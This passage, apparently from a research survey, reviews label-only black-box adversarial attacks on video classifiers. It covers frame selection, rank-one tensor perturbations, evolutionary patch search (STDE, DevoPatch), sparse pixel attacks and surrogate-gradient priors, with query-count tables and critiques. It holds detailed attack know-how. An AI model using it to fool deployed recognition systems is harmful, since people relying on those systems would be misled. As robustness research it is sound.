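| C3D, UCF-101 | 54,314 / 124,768 | 49,649 / 198,686 | 13,306 / 31,640 | 4,173 / 12,991 |
| LRCN, UCF-101 | 12,012 / 214,719 | 12,585 / 265,144 | 4,945 / 32,485 | 2,202 / 18,472 |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 21,328 / 43,975 | 29,071 / 103,051 | 4,274 / 24,370 | 2,637 / 16,067 |
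| LRCN, HMDB-51 | 24,857 / 40,073 | 29,340 / 88,081 | 4,458 / 24,064 | 2,704 / 15,742 |

Switching from Opt-attack to Sign-OPT cut the number of queries by a factor of 1.7 to 6.6. Restricting the search to fewer frames and regions cut it by a further factor of 1.5 to 3.2. In all eight comparisons, Sign-OPT's better use of labels saved more than the smaller search did. The true gap is probably wider, because Opt-attack sometimes ran out of rounds before its changes were small enough.

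The attack by Wei and colleagues does much worse in Wang and colleagues' tests than in its original paper, and takes more queries than plain Opt-attack in seven of the eight comparisons. Wang and colleagues may have tested it without the region mask. In their untargeted tests it left only 15% to 20% of pixels unchanged, close to the 17% to 27% that Wei and colleagues reported for frame selection alone and well below the 47% to 62% they reported with both masks. If the region mask was left out, these results confirm that ranking frames makes targeted attacks need more queries, here 23% to 134% more.

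The table excludes the queries used to train the network, which averaged about 17,600 for untargeted attacks and 30,100 for targeted ones. Against C3D on UCF-101, the untargeted attack saves about 9,100 queries per clip compared with Sign-OPT, so it makes up for the training queries after two clips. On HMDB-51, this takes 11 clips. An attacker with a single video to alter would use fewer queries with plain Sign-OPT. Even after training, untargeted attacks used only around 60% of their queries on the attack itself and the rest on running the frame selector.

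*RLVS* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also added a learned frame selector to Sign-OPT and achieved a similar saving, but it trained the selector during the attack on each clip. It used 37.9% fewer queries on average than Sign-OPT on the whole clip in untargeted attacks, and its average perturbation was 7.7% lower. In a test on 20 clips, the learned selector also beat randomly chosen frames on every measure.

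Part of the reward in RLVS comes from the model's confidence in the correct label and in the runner-up, so the attack isn't label-only as published. The rest of the reward needs no queries and is higher for frames that differ from one another and together represent the whole video.

Song and colleagues allowed 30,000 queries for each targeted attack. Neither SVA nor the attack by Wei and colleagues succeeded on any clip within that limit, which is consistent with the medians of 145,000 to 400,000 queries in the original paper. *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes high query counts as a problem for attacks that reduce the dimensions of a video.

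### Choosing frames without queries

Neighbouring frames are often nearly identical, and an attacker can detect this without querying the model. *QEBB* (Haghjooei and Rezghi, 2024) uses k-means clustering, a standard method for grouping similar items, to divide the 16 frames into five groups. One version of the attack changes only the frame nearest the centre of each group. It applies a saliency mask to these frames and runs Opt-attack on the parts the mask keeps, about 19% of the clip if the mask keeps 60% of each frame.

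QEBB's threat model gives the attacker the probability of the top class, but none of these steps uses it, so QEBB is a hard-label attack in practice.

QEBB reportedly needs far fewer queries than the attack by Wei and colleagues. In untargeted attacks on C3D, QEBB fooled the model on every clip with a mean of about 350 queries on both HMDB-51 and UCF-101. For Wei and colleagues' attack, Haghjooei and Rezghi measured 5,948 queries on HMDB-51 and 53,596 on UCF-101.

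Selecting frames without queries can't explain most of this difference. Wei and colleagues report that selection takes about 12% of the queries in an untargeted attack, so removing it would reduce 53,596 to about 47,000. QEBB also searches fewer dimensions, but by the earlier formula, that reduces queries only to the extent that its five frames contain more than a proportional share of the gradient. Other likely causes are fewer starting clips, fewer random directions per update, or an earlier stop. Haghjooei and Rezghi don't say how small a change had to be before the attack stopped, so we can't tell whether the two attacks stopped under the same condition.

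Representative frames are also not necessarily the ones the model relies on. Clustering finds frames that look different, and a frame can look different because the camera moved. The patch attack by Jiang, Chen and colleagues also uses differences between frames to pick keyframes. An attacker could test any choice of frames by comparing ray distances for a few sets, using about 15 queries per set.

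### Problems with leaving frames clean

A change that is hard to see in a still frame can become an obvious flicker when the video plays, for example if frame 5 is altered and frames 4 and 6 are clean. *TenAd* (Haghjooei and Rezghi, 2025) raises this objection to SVA and to the attack by Wei and colleagues, and shows an example in which the altered frame stands out from its neighbours. The average perturbation over the whole clip doesn't capture this flicker.

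The target model may also skip the altered frames. Video-language models, which answer questions about a video in text, usually process only a sample of its frames, so *FeatureFool* repeats the same change in every frame.

Whether changing fewer frames saves queries in a hard-label attack depends on how the model samples frames. If it always takes the same frames from a clip, changes to other frames never affect the label, and the attacker can find the useful frames by querying. If it samples at random, the same video may get different labels. Suppose a model picks eight of 16 frames at random for each query and the attacker has altered three. All three reach the model in 10% of queries, and none do in another 10%. The attacker would have to repeat queries to find out whether a change works, which could offset the queries saved by searching fewer frames.

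### TenAd: one simple pattern for the whole clip

TenAd changes every frame but allows only very simple patterns. It treats the clip as a tensor, an array of numbers with several indices, in this case column, row, colour and frame. A perturbation E is a rank-one tensor if each of its values is a product of one number for each index:

E(i, j, k, t) = λ · a(i) · b(j) · c(k) · d(t),

where λ sets the overall size. For the running example, a and b have 112 numbers each, c has 3 and d has 16. The attacker therefore searches 243 values instead of 602,112, or about one for every 2,500.

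In a frame with two columns and two rows, a = (1, 2) and b = (1, 3) produce the values 1 and 3 in the first column and 2 and 6 in the second. If d = (1, −1), the second frame gets the same pattern with the signs reversed. Every frame in a rank-one perturbation has the same pattern, apart from its strength and sign. Uniform brightening is rank-one, and so is a single-coloured rectangular patch that stays in one place. Diagonal lines and moving patches are not rank-one.

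The search follows Opt-attack, except that the attacker tests a random change to each of the four lists separately, so each update takes four distance measurements plus one for the current pattern. The starting lists can come from a tensor decomposition, which breaks a video down into rank-one patterns without querying the model.

Haghjooei and Rezghi tested TenAd on C3D with 16-frame clips, using only the model's top label. All the attacks were untargeted. TenAd fooled the model on 99.2% of HMDB-51 clips and 98.1% of UCF-101 clips. The table lists the mean number of queries and the reported mean absolute perturbation for each attack, including their earlier results for QEBB. V-BAD is the score-based attack described earlier.

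| Attack | Queries, HMDB-51 | Queries, UCF-101 | Perturbation, HMDB-51 | Perturbation, UCF-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-BAD | 68,584 | 71,481 | 59.6 | 56.5 |
| Wei and colleagues' attack | 5,948 | 53,596 | 94.3 | 96.2 |
| SVA | 3,329 | 4,474 | 56.8 | 53.2 |
| QEBB | 349 | 352 | 95.8 | 96.2 |
| TenAd | 22 | 22 | 73.4 | 68.6 |

Twenty-two queries are very few for a search of this kind. In the worked example of Opt-attack, measuring the first distance took 12 queries and each later one took 8. At that rate, TenAd would need 44 queries before its first update. Unless its distance measurements were much coarser, most of the attacks must have succeeded with the starting pattern or something close to it. The result is then better evidence of how easily simple patterns fool C3D than of how quickly a 243-value search improves them.

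That makes the size of the change crucial, but it is unclear from the published numbers. The reported average change of 70 steps out of 255 would be about as large as the difference between two unrelated clips. Haghjooei and Rezghi also report an average over only the altered frames, which for TenAd is 4.59 on HMDB-51 and 4.29 on UCF-101. TenAd alters every frame, so the two averages should be equal, but one is 16 times the other. The larger number is probably a sum over the 16 frames. V-BAD's results support this reading, because its published limit of 5% of the pixel range doesn't allow an average change above 13 steps.

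If so, TenAd changed each value by between 4 and 5 steps on average, which would be impressive for 22 queries. But this explanation doesn't fit well with the structural similarity scores that Haghjooei and Rezghi also reported. Structural similarity compares local patterns of light and dark, and equals 1 for identical frames. TenAd scored 0.39 and 0.42, and V-BAD scored below 0.0001. A change of about 4 steps per value would normally give a far higher score than either attack got.

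One of Haghjooei and Rezghi's demonstrations raises another doubt. They added a large constant, such as 256, to every value in a clip and reported that the model misclassified the result although the frames looked almost the same. On a scale from 0 to 255, adding 256 to every value should turn the clip white. But if software stores each value in eight bits without first capping it at 255, adding 256 brings the value back to where it started. The displayed frames would then look unchanged while the model received numbers far outside the normal range. Haghjooei and Rezghi don't explain how they displayed the frames, and their formula for the final clip has no step that keeps its values in range.

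Even without these doubts, such a small search space forces the attacker to make a larger change to the video. As a rough guide, suppose the patterns TenAd can reach from its current one contain 1% of the squared gradient. By the formula at the start of this section, the attacker needs only about 4% as many labels as when searching the whole clip, but the shortest change that alters the label is ten times as long. TenAd could therefore be very efficient for an attacker who accepts a fairly large change and useless for one who needs a very small one.

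Two further tests would help settle how well TenAd works. The first is to run TenAd and Sign-OPT on the same clips, with the same perturbation limit and only valid pixel values. The second is to add random rank-one patterns of the same size without any search. If those fooled C3D nearly as often as TenAd does, the low query count would be due mainly to the simple patterns, and the optimisation would add little.

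## How does evolutionary search place patches in a video using labels alone?

An attacker who pastes pieces of a billiards clip over a surfing clip only has to choose which frames to cover and where to put the corners of each patch, since the billiards clip supplies the pixel values. Corners move by whole pixels, and a frame either has a patch or doesn't, so Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack have no gradient to estimate. In 2023, Jiang, Chen and colleagues used an evolutionary search for this problem in an attack they named STDE (spatial-temporal differential evolution).

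An evolutionary search keeps one or more candidate solutions, makes altered copies, and keeps the copies that rank higher. Differential evolution keeps a population of candidates. To make a new one, it takes the difference between two members of the population and adds it to a third. While the candidates are spread out, the differences are large and the search takes big steps. As the candidates become more alike, the steps shrink without anyone having to set a step size. In the classic version, the new candidate then takes some of its values from an existing one, which is called crossover. The search keeps the result only if it ranks higher.

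Like most of the hard-label attacks described earlier, label-only versions of evolutionary search start with candidates that already fool the model, then rank them by how little of the original video each one changes.

### An early version with a single candidate

In 2019, Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, applied this idea to still photographs of faces. They minimised

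L(x*) = D(x*, x) if x* fools the model, and ∞ otherwise,

where x is the original photograph, x* the altered one and D the L2 distance. A "dodging" attack, which stops the model from recognising a person, starts from random noise. An "impersonation" attack starts from a photograph of the person to be imitated. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a random change for a 45-by-45 image, which has 6,075 values, and set all but a twentieth of them to zero. Values that featured in earlier successes are more likely to stay.
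2. Enlarge the change to 112 by 112 pixels and add a small step towards the original photograph.
3. Submit the result. If it still fools the model and is closer to the original, it replaces the current image.

The step towards the original matters because a random direction in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to the line to the original, so a purely random change nearly always increases the distance. The attack makes this step longer when more than a fifth of recent candidates succeed and shorter when fewer do.

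This search uses one parent and one child per round, so it isn't differential evolution. It has a lot in common with the Boundary Attack but was much faster. The table gives the typical change per pixel value, in steps out of 255, for dodging attacks on ArcFace, a face recognition model. The figures are square roots of the average squared changes that Dong and colleagues reported.

| Queries | Boundary Attack | Opt-attack | Dong and colleagues' attack |
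|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39.5 | 31.2 | 13.5 |
| 5,000 | 32.3 | 18.7 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 13.0 | 1.8 |
| 100,000 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Most of the lead is gone by 100,000 queries. Dong and colleagues also tested the parts of the attack separately. At 10,000 queries, the evolutionary learning of which values to change reduced the mean squared change by 38%. Shrinking the search space from 37,632 values to 6,075 appears to have helped more, reducing the mean squared change by a further factor of five.

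### DevoPatch: four numbers per image

Patches allow a far smaller search space. In *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) presented DevoPatch, which they believed to be the first hard-label patch attack on images. It defines a patch by the coordinates of two opposite corners and fills it with the pixels from the same place in a target image, so the attacker searches over just four whole numbers.

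A 224-by-224 image has about 624 million such rectangles. If each query could rule out half of the remaining rectangles, 30 queries would be enough to identify one. DevoPatch's queries can't split the candidates that evenly, but the attack still has far fewer possibilities to search than one that changes pixel values.

The search keeps ten rectangles that fool the model. To make a new one, it takes the best of the ten, adds the difference between two others, and moves each coordinate by −1, 0 or +1 at random. The new rectangle replaces the worst of the ten if it fools the model and changes fewer pixels.

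Chen, Li and colleagues tested DevoPatch on 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, allowing up to 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 50,000 for targeted ones. It fooled every network on every image. The patches covered 10% to 15% of the image in untargeted attacks and 24% to 26% in targeted ones. The attacks used about 1,260 to 1,350 queries on average.

Those averages count the queries until the patch reached its smallest size, not until the first success, and the search then continued until its budget ran out. In targeted attacks on ResNet-152, an image network, the search found its best patch after an average of 1,262 queries, and the other 48,700 brought no improvement. Once the ten rectangles are identical, the differences between them are all zero and only the random moves remain. Four coordinates allow only 81 combinations of those moves, so the search soon runs out of new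 rectangles to try.

A second experiment supports this explanation. Multiplying the differences by a larger number keeps the rectangles apart for longer, and the search then goes on improving:

| Differences multiplied by | Untargeted area | Queries to reach it | Targeted area | Queries to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 1,350 | 23.8% | 1,262 |
| 2 | 7.8% | 6,488 | 21.5% | 6,205 |
| 4 | 6.9% | 7,083 | 21.2% | 6,909 |

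Chen, Li and colleagues chose a multiplier of 1 because it used the fewest queries. That is reasonable if queries are limited, but the count was low partly because the search got stuck early.

### What STDE has to search

STDE extends DevoPatch to video. It gives each frame a rectangle, filled from the corresponding frame of a target clip, and an on/off bit that determines whether the frame is a keyframe. In the 16-frame running example, the attacker searches 80 values (64 corner coordinates and 16 bits) instead of 602,112.

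There are still about 2^403 possible arrangements of patches across 16 frames, because each 112-by-112 frame can have no patch or any of 38.6 million rectangles. Identifying one arrangement would take at least 404 yes-or-no answers.

To compare candidates, STDE uses a fitness function, in which lower is better:

g(x_adv) = ‖x − x_adv‖₀ − λ · I_t if the model gives the wanted label, and ∞ otherwise.

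The first term measures how much of the video the patches change. I_t measures how much the patches in different frames overlap. To calculate it, the attacker counts how many patches cover each pixel position and adds up the counts above one. The weight λ is 1 in the main experiments. Jiang, Chen and colleagues included I_t because they expected patches that stay in the same place to look more like a continuous action to the model.

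With λ = 1, the formula works only if the first term counts a pixel's three colour values separately. Each patched pixel then adds 3 to the fitness if no other patch covers that position and 2 if another does. If the first term counted each pixel once, overlapping pixels would add nothing, and the search could enlarge patches where they overlap without increasing the fitness.

The attacker can calculate both terms on their own computer, because they know where they put the patches. They use each query only to learn whether the fitness is the calculated value or infinity.

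This also means that some queries are unnecessary. If a new candidate's patches are too large for it to enter the population, its label can't change the outcome. The published STDE algorithm submits these candidates anyway and counts them as queries. Checking the size first would lead to the same choices with fewer queries.

### Finding the first candidates

STDE starts with 15 candidates that already fool the model, built using a procedure described in the paper's *Supplementary Material*. For each candidate, the attacker picks 60% of the frames at random, or 70% in a targeted attack. The top-left corner of each patch goes somewhere in the first 40% of the frame's height and width, and the bottom-right corner somewhere in the last 40%. An average patch is then 60% as high and wide as the frame, so the patches cover roughly 22% of the video in an untargeted attack and 25% in a targeted one.

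If this doesn't fool the model, the attacker draws again. After 11 failures the patches expand to nearly the whole frame, and after 12 they appear in every frame. The thirteenth attempt is the target clip with one row and one column of pixels missing from each frame, so the model almost certainly gives it the label the attacker wants. Finding all 15 candidates therefore takes between 15 and about 195 queries.

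### One round of the search

Each round produces one new candidate. Mutation combines the best candidate in the population with two others, i and j, chosen at random:

P_new = P_best + γ · (P_i − P_j)

FK_new = FK_best ∧ (FK_i ∨ FK_j)

P is the list of corner coordinates, FK is the list of on/off bits, and γ is 1 in the main experiments. The symbol ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and".

Suppose that in one frame the best candidate has a patch from (30, 40) to (70, 90), candidate i has one from (28, 44) to (74, 88), and candidate j has one from (25, 41) to (75, 92). Subtracting j's coordinates from i's gives +3 and +3 for the first corner and −1 and −4 for the second. Adding these differences to the best candidate's corners gives a new patch from (33, 43) to (69, 86), with an area of 1,548 pixels instead of 2,000.

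For the keyframes, take a clip of eight frames:

| Step | Keyframe bits |
|---|---|
| Candidate i | 10010001 |
| Candidate j | 01000100 |
| On in i or j | 11010101 |
| Best candidate | 11010110 |
| New candidate: on in the best and in i or j | 11010100 |

Frame 7 loses its patch because neither i nor j had one there. Frame 8 gets no patch, even though i had one there, because the best candidate didn't. Mutation can only remove keyframes from the best candidate's list. At the start of an untargeted attack, when each frame has a 60% chance of being a keyframe, each of the best candidate's keyframes has an 84% chance of being kept, so the new candidate loses about 1.5 of roughly ten keyframes.

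Crossover moves every corner coordinate by −1, 0 or +1 and switches one randomly chosen frame on or off, or two in targeted attacks, so it can bring frames back. In the example, switching frame 7 would restore its patch. Unlike classic crossover, it doesn't mix values from two candidates. Chen, Li and colleagues explain that swapping individual coordinates could put a rectangle's corners in the wrong order.

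The attacker then submits the new clip. If its fitness is lower than the worst candidate's, the clip replaces that candidate in the population. Otherwise, the attacker discards it.

STDE chooses keyframes by combining the on/off lists of candidates that worked. Jiang, Chen and colleagues call this step "temporal difference", although it never compares the contents of frames.

The attacker gets one label per candidate, even though each candidate changes all the patches at once. If a candidate safely shrinks nine patches but moves a tenth off an essential part of the billiard table, the whole candidate fails, and the attacker can't tell which patch caused the failure. Attempts to restore frames to their clean state are also likely to fail. When only four of 16 frames are patched, switching a random frame on or off adds a patch to a clean frame three times out of four, which usually increases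 the total patched area.

### Results on three video models

Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested STDE on C3D, a non-local network and TPN, with the same query budgets as DevoPatch. STDE had a fooling rate of 100% in every test. The last column gives the targeted result for a version that changes only the corners and doesn't search for keyframes.

| Target model and dataset | Untargeted area | Untargeted queries | Targeted area | Targeted queries | Targeted area, no keyframe search |
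|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 4.06% | 2,600 | 18.7% | 2,700 | 24.9% |
| C3D, Kinetics-400 | 2.06% | 1,800 | 26.1% | 8,310 | 36.3% |
| Non-local, UCF-101 | 0.70% | 2,620 | 9.3% | 2,820 | 12.0% |
| Non-local, Kinetics-400 | 1.03% | 2,783 | 7.0% | 3,751 | 18.4% |
| TPN, UCF-101 | 3.64% | 2,730 | 9.4% | 2,850 | 10.9% |
| TPN, Kinetics-400 | 6.14% | 2,798 | 20.0% | 3,677 | 22.1% |

The patches cover 3% of the video on average in untargeted attacks and 15% in targeted ones. Patches that cover 4% of a 16-frame video but appear in only four frames would cover 16% of each of those frames.

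The six average query counts on UCF-101 are surprisingly similar, all between 2,600 and 2,850, although the areas range from 0.7% to 18.7% and the targeted attacks could use five times as many queries. Jiang, Chen and colleagues define the count only as the average number of queries over all videos. They probably followed the DevoPatch convention and counted queries only up to the last improvement. If so, the targeted attack on C3D with UCF-101 stopped improving after an average of 2,700 queries, about 5% of its budget.

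### Which parts make the patches smaller?

Searching for keyframes in STDE reduced the average patched area by 27% in targeted attacks and 12% in untargeted ones. The number of queries fell by 2% to 8% in targeted attacks, while in untargeted attacks the change ranged from an 8% fall to a 23% rise. Choosing frames therefore makes the attack less visible for about the same number of queries. The area fell most, from 18.4% to 7.0%, in targeted attacks on the non-local network with Kinetics-400, the only set-up with 32 frames. Longer clips may contain more frames that can be left clean, but one result isn't enough to establish this.

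Crossover mattered most in targeted attacks. Without it, the search converged too early and the occluded area rose by 20%. Jiang, Chen and colleagues don't make clear whether that increase is relative or in percentage points.

Texture mattered most. In untargeted attacks, patches filled with random noise or plain colours also worked, but they increased the area by 5%, again probably in percentage points. In targeted attacks, they couldn't produce any starting candidates, because the model won't classify a clip as billiards however much of the screen is covered in plain grey. Chen, Li and colleagues had found the same for images. Untargeted patches in a single colour covered 13.5% to 15.3% of the image, compared with 10.0% for patches from a natural image, and targeted single-colour patches almost never succeeded.

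The target clip doesn't have to come from the model's training data. When Jiang, Chen and colleagues took textures from ten YouTube videos instead, every attack still succeeded, and the patches covered a similar or smaller area.

Other settings made less difference. In tests on a separate set of UCF-101 clips, the targeted area was 21.5% with the overlap term's weight at λ = 0, 20.7% at λ = 1 and 22.1% at λ = 2. The *Supplementary Material* describes the improvement at λ = 1 as significant, but changing the share of frames that start with a patch moved the area by up to a percentage point with no clear pattern, so an improvement of 0.8 points could be chance.

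In STDE, larger mutations had the opposite effect from the one in DevoPatch. With γ = 4, the untargeted area rose from 3.9% to 5.8% and the targeted area from 20.7% to 26.2%. This may be because STDE moves up to 64 coordinates at once and also multiplies the random moves by γ, so a large mutation is more likely to spoil at least one patch. Increasing the population from 15 to 30 candidates reduced the targeted area from 20.8% to 19.8% but raised the average query count from 2,700 to 4,850.

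### What the 100% fooling rate means

STDE's fooling rate is almost entirely a result of its starting point, because Jiang, Chen and colleagues used only target clips that the model classified correctly and that came from a different class than the clean clip.

The procedure must have needed large starting patches fairly often. In targeted attacks on C3D with Kinetics-400, the final patches covered 26.1% of the video on average, slightly more than the 25% that an average first draw covers. If the first draws had usually worked, the search would have ended below 25%.

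They also tested the same kind of search without this guarantee, in a version that places bullet-screen comments and fills the letters with the target clip. Comments can't grow to cover the whole video, so the attack has no successful candidate to fall back on. In targeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101, it fooled the model on only 23.8% of clips, with comments covering 23.4% of the video. The rectangular patches succeeded on every clip and covered less of the video, 18.7% on average. Letters also break up the picture more than rectangles do, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

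STDE does well against the other label-only attacks in the study when judged by occluded area, the more informative measure here. But those attacks were at a disadvantage because Jiang, Chen and colleagues took four patch attacks designed to use scores and gave them labels instead. Even when BSCA was given scores again, it had a lower fooling rate than STDE in all six set-ups, though BSCA can only add comments to the video.

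Patch-RS, one of the other three, illustrates the problem. It belongs to a family of random-search attacks called Sparse-RS, which try small random changes to a patch and keep those that improve the score. In *Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran Sparse-RS using the model's scores, on the same type of network and the same dataset. The table compares the results for C3D on UCF-101.

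| Attack and feedback | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS, scores (Tang) | 98% fooled, 5.0% area, 214 queries | 57% fooled, 5.0% area, 14,013 queries |
| Patch-RS, labels (Jiang, Chen) | 26.7% fooled, 5.9% area, 6,567 queries | 4.0% fooled, 25.0% area, 47,811 queries |
| STDE, labels (Jiang, Chen) | 100% fooled, 4.1% area, 2,600 queries | 100% fooled, 18.7% area, 2,700 queries |

The two studies trained their networks separately, and Tang and colleagues allowed up to 300,000 queries per clip. Their averages also seem to exclude failures, since a single failed attack using the full budget would have raised the average over 100 clips by 3,000. Even so, these differences are unlikely to explain a fall in the untargeted fooling rate from 98% to 27%. Patch-RS relies on small improvements in the score, and labels alone reveal no improvement until the attack succeeds. Its poor results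 in the STDE study are therefore weak evidence of how well a random search designed for labels could work.

TPA, which uses reinforcement learning to place patches, is a closer comparison because Jiang, Chen and colleagues gave it the same target-clip textures. In targeted attacks, it fooled the models on 52% to 83% of clips, compared with 1% to 7% for Patch-RS. Much of the success in targeted attacks therefore seems to come from the texture. STDE still used smaller patches and fewer queries than TPA in every targeted test. For example, on the non-local network with Kinetics-400, TPA covered 18.8% of the video and succeeded on 52% of clips after an average of 27,729 queries, while STDE covered 7.0% of the video and averaged 3,751 queries.

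However, TPA searches for a successful position for patches of a fixed size, while STDE starts with patches that already succeed and shrinks them. A fairer test of the evolutionary search would start from the same 15 candidates, keep only the best, and repeatedly try small random changes to its corners and keyframes. If that produced patches of nearly the same size, the starting point and the texture would explain most of STDE's performance. Jiang, Chen and colleagues didn't include this comparison.

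### Patches that viewers can see

Tang and colleagues instead criticise STDE for its large patches, which they describe as "affecting the viewer's understanding of the core video content". The objection is fair for targeted attacks, where the patches cover between 7% and 26% of the video on average. For untargeted attacks on C3D, however, where the patches cover only about 4% of the video, Jiang, Chen and colleagues report that STDE's clips look much closer to the originals than BSCA's, with a structural similarity of 0.978 compared with 0.864.

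Large patches also make it less clear that the model has made a mistake. If a quarter of a surfing video shows a billiard table, "billiards" isn't an absurd label. Both teams used heat maps to see which regions influenced the prediction, and in targeted attacks these were mainly the patches. A classifier that must give one label to a video showing two activities will sometimes pick the one that fills less of the screen. The small untargeted patches are stronger evidence of a weakness, especially on the non-local network, where covering about 1% of the video was enough to change the label.

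Tang and colleagues' own method, the Stylized Logo Attack, pastes a logo near a corner of the video and recolours it to resemble the target class. It penalises logos that are large or far from a corner. In targeted attacks on UCF-101 and HMDB-51, it fooled C3D and I3D on 55% to 76% of clips. The logos covered about 5% to 6% of the video, and the attacks took about 7,100 to 11,500 queries on average. The attack needs scores at every stage, and Tang and colleagues didn't run STDE for comparison. We can't compare the two properly because we can't tell from the published averages how many of STDE's targeted patches shrank to 5% of the video.

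*Diffusion Patch Attack With Spatial-Temporal Cross-Evolution for Video Recognition* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2024) presents a later evolutionary patch attack. According to its title, the attack combines an evolutionary search across space and time with diffusion, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The title doesn't show whether the attack uses only labels, as STDE does, because evolutionary searches can also use scores. Other researchers have used only labels but replaced rectangles with scattered single pixels, which are harder to see but give the attacker far more positions to search.

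## Can a local model save queries against the target?

An attacker who runs a surrogate model locally can test any number of clips on it without querying the target, and can compute its gradients exactly. Changes that fool one network often work at least partly on another, especially if both were trained on similar data. The attacker can therefore use the surrogate to find a starting clip close to the original, or a direction worth searching, and save the queries for correcting the surrogate's errors.

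The main label-only example for video is V-DSA, from *Towards Decision-based Sparse Attacks on Video Recognition* (2023). It changes scattered pixels instead of rectangles and chooses them with an evolutionary search, as the earlier SparseEvo attack does for still images.

### SparseEvo: evolving a set of pixels

*Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) introduces SparseEvo, an attack designed to change as few pixels as possible. Finding the smallest set of pixels is NP-hard, so no known method can guarantee finding it in a reasonable time.

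SparseEvo avoids searching for colours by copying them from a second image, which belongs to the target class in a targeted attack. Each candidate is then a list of bits, one per pixel. A 1 copies the pixel from the second image and a 0 keeps the original, so a 224-by-224 image needs 50,176 bits. Each round has three steps:

1. Combine the bits of the best candidate and two random others, using a binary form of differential evolution.
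2. Switch off a random fraction of the 1s, which restores those pixels to their original colours.
3. Submit the resulting image, and keep or discard it by the same rule as in STDE.

Pointwise, an earlier label-only attack, greedily restores the original values while keeping the image adversarial. At one pixel per query, a single pass over the image would take 50,176 queries. SparseEvo restores many pixels at once, and Vo and colleagues found that it needed significantly fewer queries than Pointwise in untargeted and targeted attacks. In one targeted example, it changed only 78 pixels to make a model label a traffic light as a street sign. *RLGPA* (2026), which presents a newer sparse attack, still describes SparseEvo as performing strongly against convolutional networks and transformers.

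Restoring many pixels at once works best early in the search. Suppose the attacker restores 20 pixels and the attack fails if any of them was essential. The attempt succeeds 36% of the time if 5% of the copied pixels are essential, but only about once in a million tries if half are. SparseEvo partly adjusts for this by restoring a fixed fraction of the copied pixels, so it restores fewer as the set shrinks.

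### V-DSA: a starting video from image models

Applied directly to the running example, SparseEvo would have to search over 200,704 bits, one for every pixel in all 16 frames. One part of V-DSA uses local models to provide a starting point, and the other makes this search smaller.

The first part, the cross-modal generator, alters each frame without querying the target. It relies on similarities between the features that image and video classifiers use. Both have to recognise objects and textures, for example, so a change that hides the surfboard from an image classifier may also mislead a video classifier. The attacker doesn't need a local video model, and public image models are easy to find. V-BAD uses image networks in a similar way.

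The altered frames form what the paper calls the transfer video, and V-DSA builds its first population from it. A transfer video can be much closer to the original than a clip of another class, but it may not fool the target. The attacker can check whether it does with one query.

The second part uses optical flow, which estimates how far and in which direction each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. If the surfboard moves three pixels to the right, optical flow links each of its pixels to the one three pixels further right in the next frame. V-DSA uses these links to group the changed pixels across frames, so the search can treat each group as one choice.

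Optical flow could save many queries. If it tracked every pixel of the first frame through the whole clip, the attacker would choose among 12,544 paths instead of 200,704 pixels. Suppose the attack has to change 19 paths, or 304 pixels. Identifying any 304 pixels out of 200,704 takes at least 3,280 yes-or-no answers, while identifying 19 paths out of 12,544 takes about 200. The saving would be smaller on real clips, because objects leave the frame or pass behind one another, and some paths include pixels that didn't need to change.

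V-DSA also searches from coarse to fine to avoid getting stuck in a poor solution. For example, an attacker could start with paths of 8-by-8-pixel blocks, which gives 196 groups, and later split the useful blocks into smaller ones. V-DSA balances the number of changed pixels between frames and makes the changes follow the motion, which should reduce the flicker that attacks on a few keyframes can cause.

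The abstract claims state-of-the-art effectiveness and imperceptibility but gives no success rates, query counts or budgets. It also calls the work the first study of sparse video attacks, which can only be true in a narrow sense because the paper itself cites *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2021). The abstract doesn't separate the effect of the transfer video from that of the optical-flow search, so better evidence on how many queries a surrogate saves comes from work on images.

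### How many labels is a surrogate's direction worth?

Let α be the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's true gradient. By the one-bit formula, q labels give an expected squared cosine of about 2q/(πd). Setting this equal to α² shows how many labels the attacker would need to find an equally good direction without a surrogate:

q = (π/2) · d · α².

| Cosine of the surrogate's direction (α) | One 224×224 image | 16 frames, 112×112 | 16 frames, 224×224 |
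|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24 labels | 95 | 380 |
| 0.03 | 210 | 850 | 3,400 |
| 0.1 | 2,400 | 9,500 | 37,800 |

Even a direction at 84 degrees to the true gradient (a cosine of 0.1) is as useful as thousands of labels. It saves more labels for a video than for an image, because a larger search space makes random directions worse but doesn't directly affect the surrogate. This assumes that α is as high for video models as for image models, which may not be true.

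### Prior-OPT: mixing surrogate gradients with labels

Ma and colleagues built this idea into Sign-OPT. They call a surrogate's gradient a prior, meaning information the attacker has before querying. The attacker doesn't know α, so it is hard to decide how much to trust the prior.

The simpler version, Prior-Sign-OPT, treats the prior like one of Sign-OPT's random directions, recording only a sign for it and giving it the same weight as the rest. This wastes a good prior, because with 200 directions, even a perfect prior would give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is only about 0.07.

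Prior-OPT measures how useful the prior is. With one surrogate, each round works as follows:

1. Find the surrogate's own decision boundary along the current direction θ, and compute the gradient there. This takes no queries to the target.
2. Draw q − 1 random directions and make them perpendicular to the prior and to each other.
3. Combine the random directions into a single vector by their signs, as in Sign-OPT.
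4. Measure the slope of the ray distance g on the target along the prior and along the combined vector, using binary searches. Weight each of the two by its slope and add them together.

The expected squared cosine of the result is

α² + (1 − α²) · (1/(d − 1)) · (2(q − 2)/π + 1).

This is the surrogate's squared cosine plus the contribution from the labels in the remaining directions. In the running example, with q = 200 and α = 0.1, the typical cosine rises from about 0.015 to 0.101. The extra slopes take about 30 queries per round if each precise distance takes 15, as in the earlier examples.

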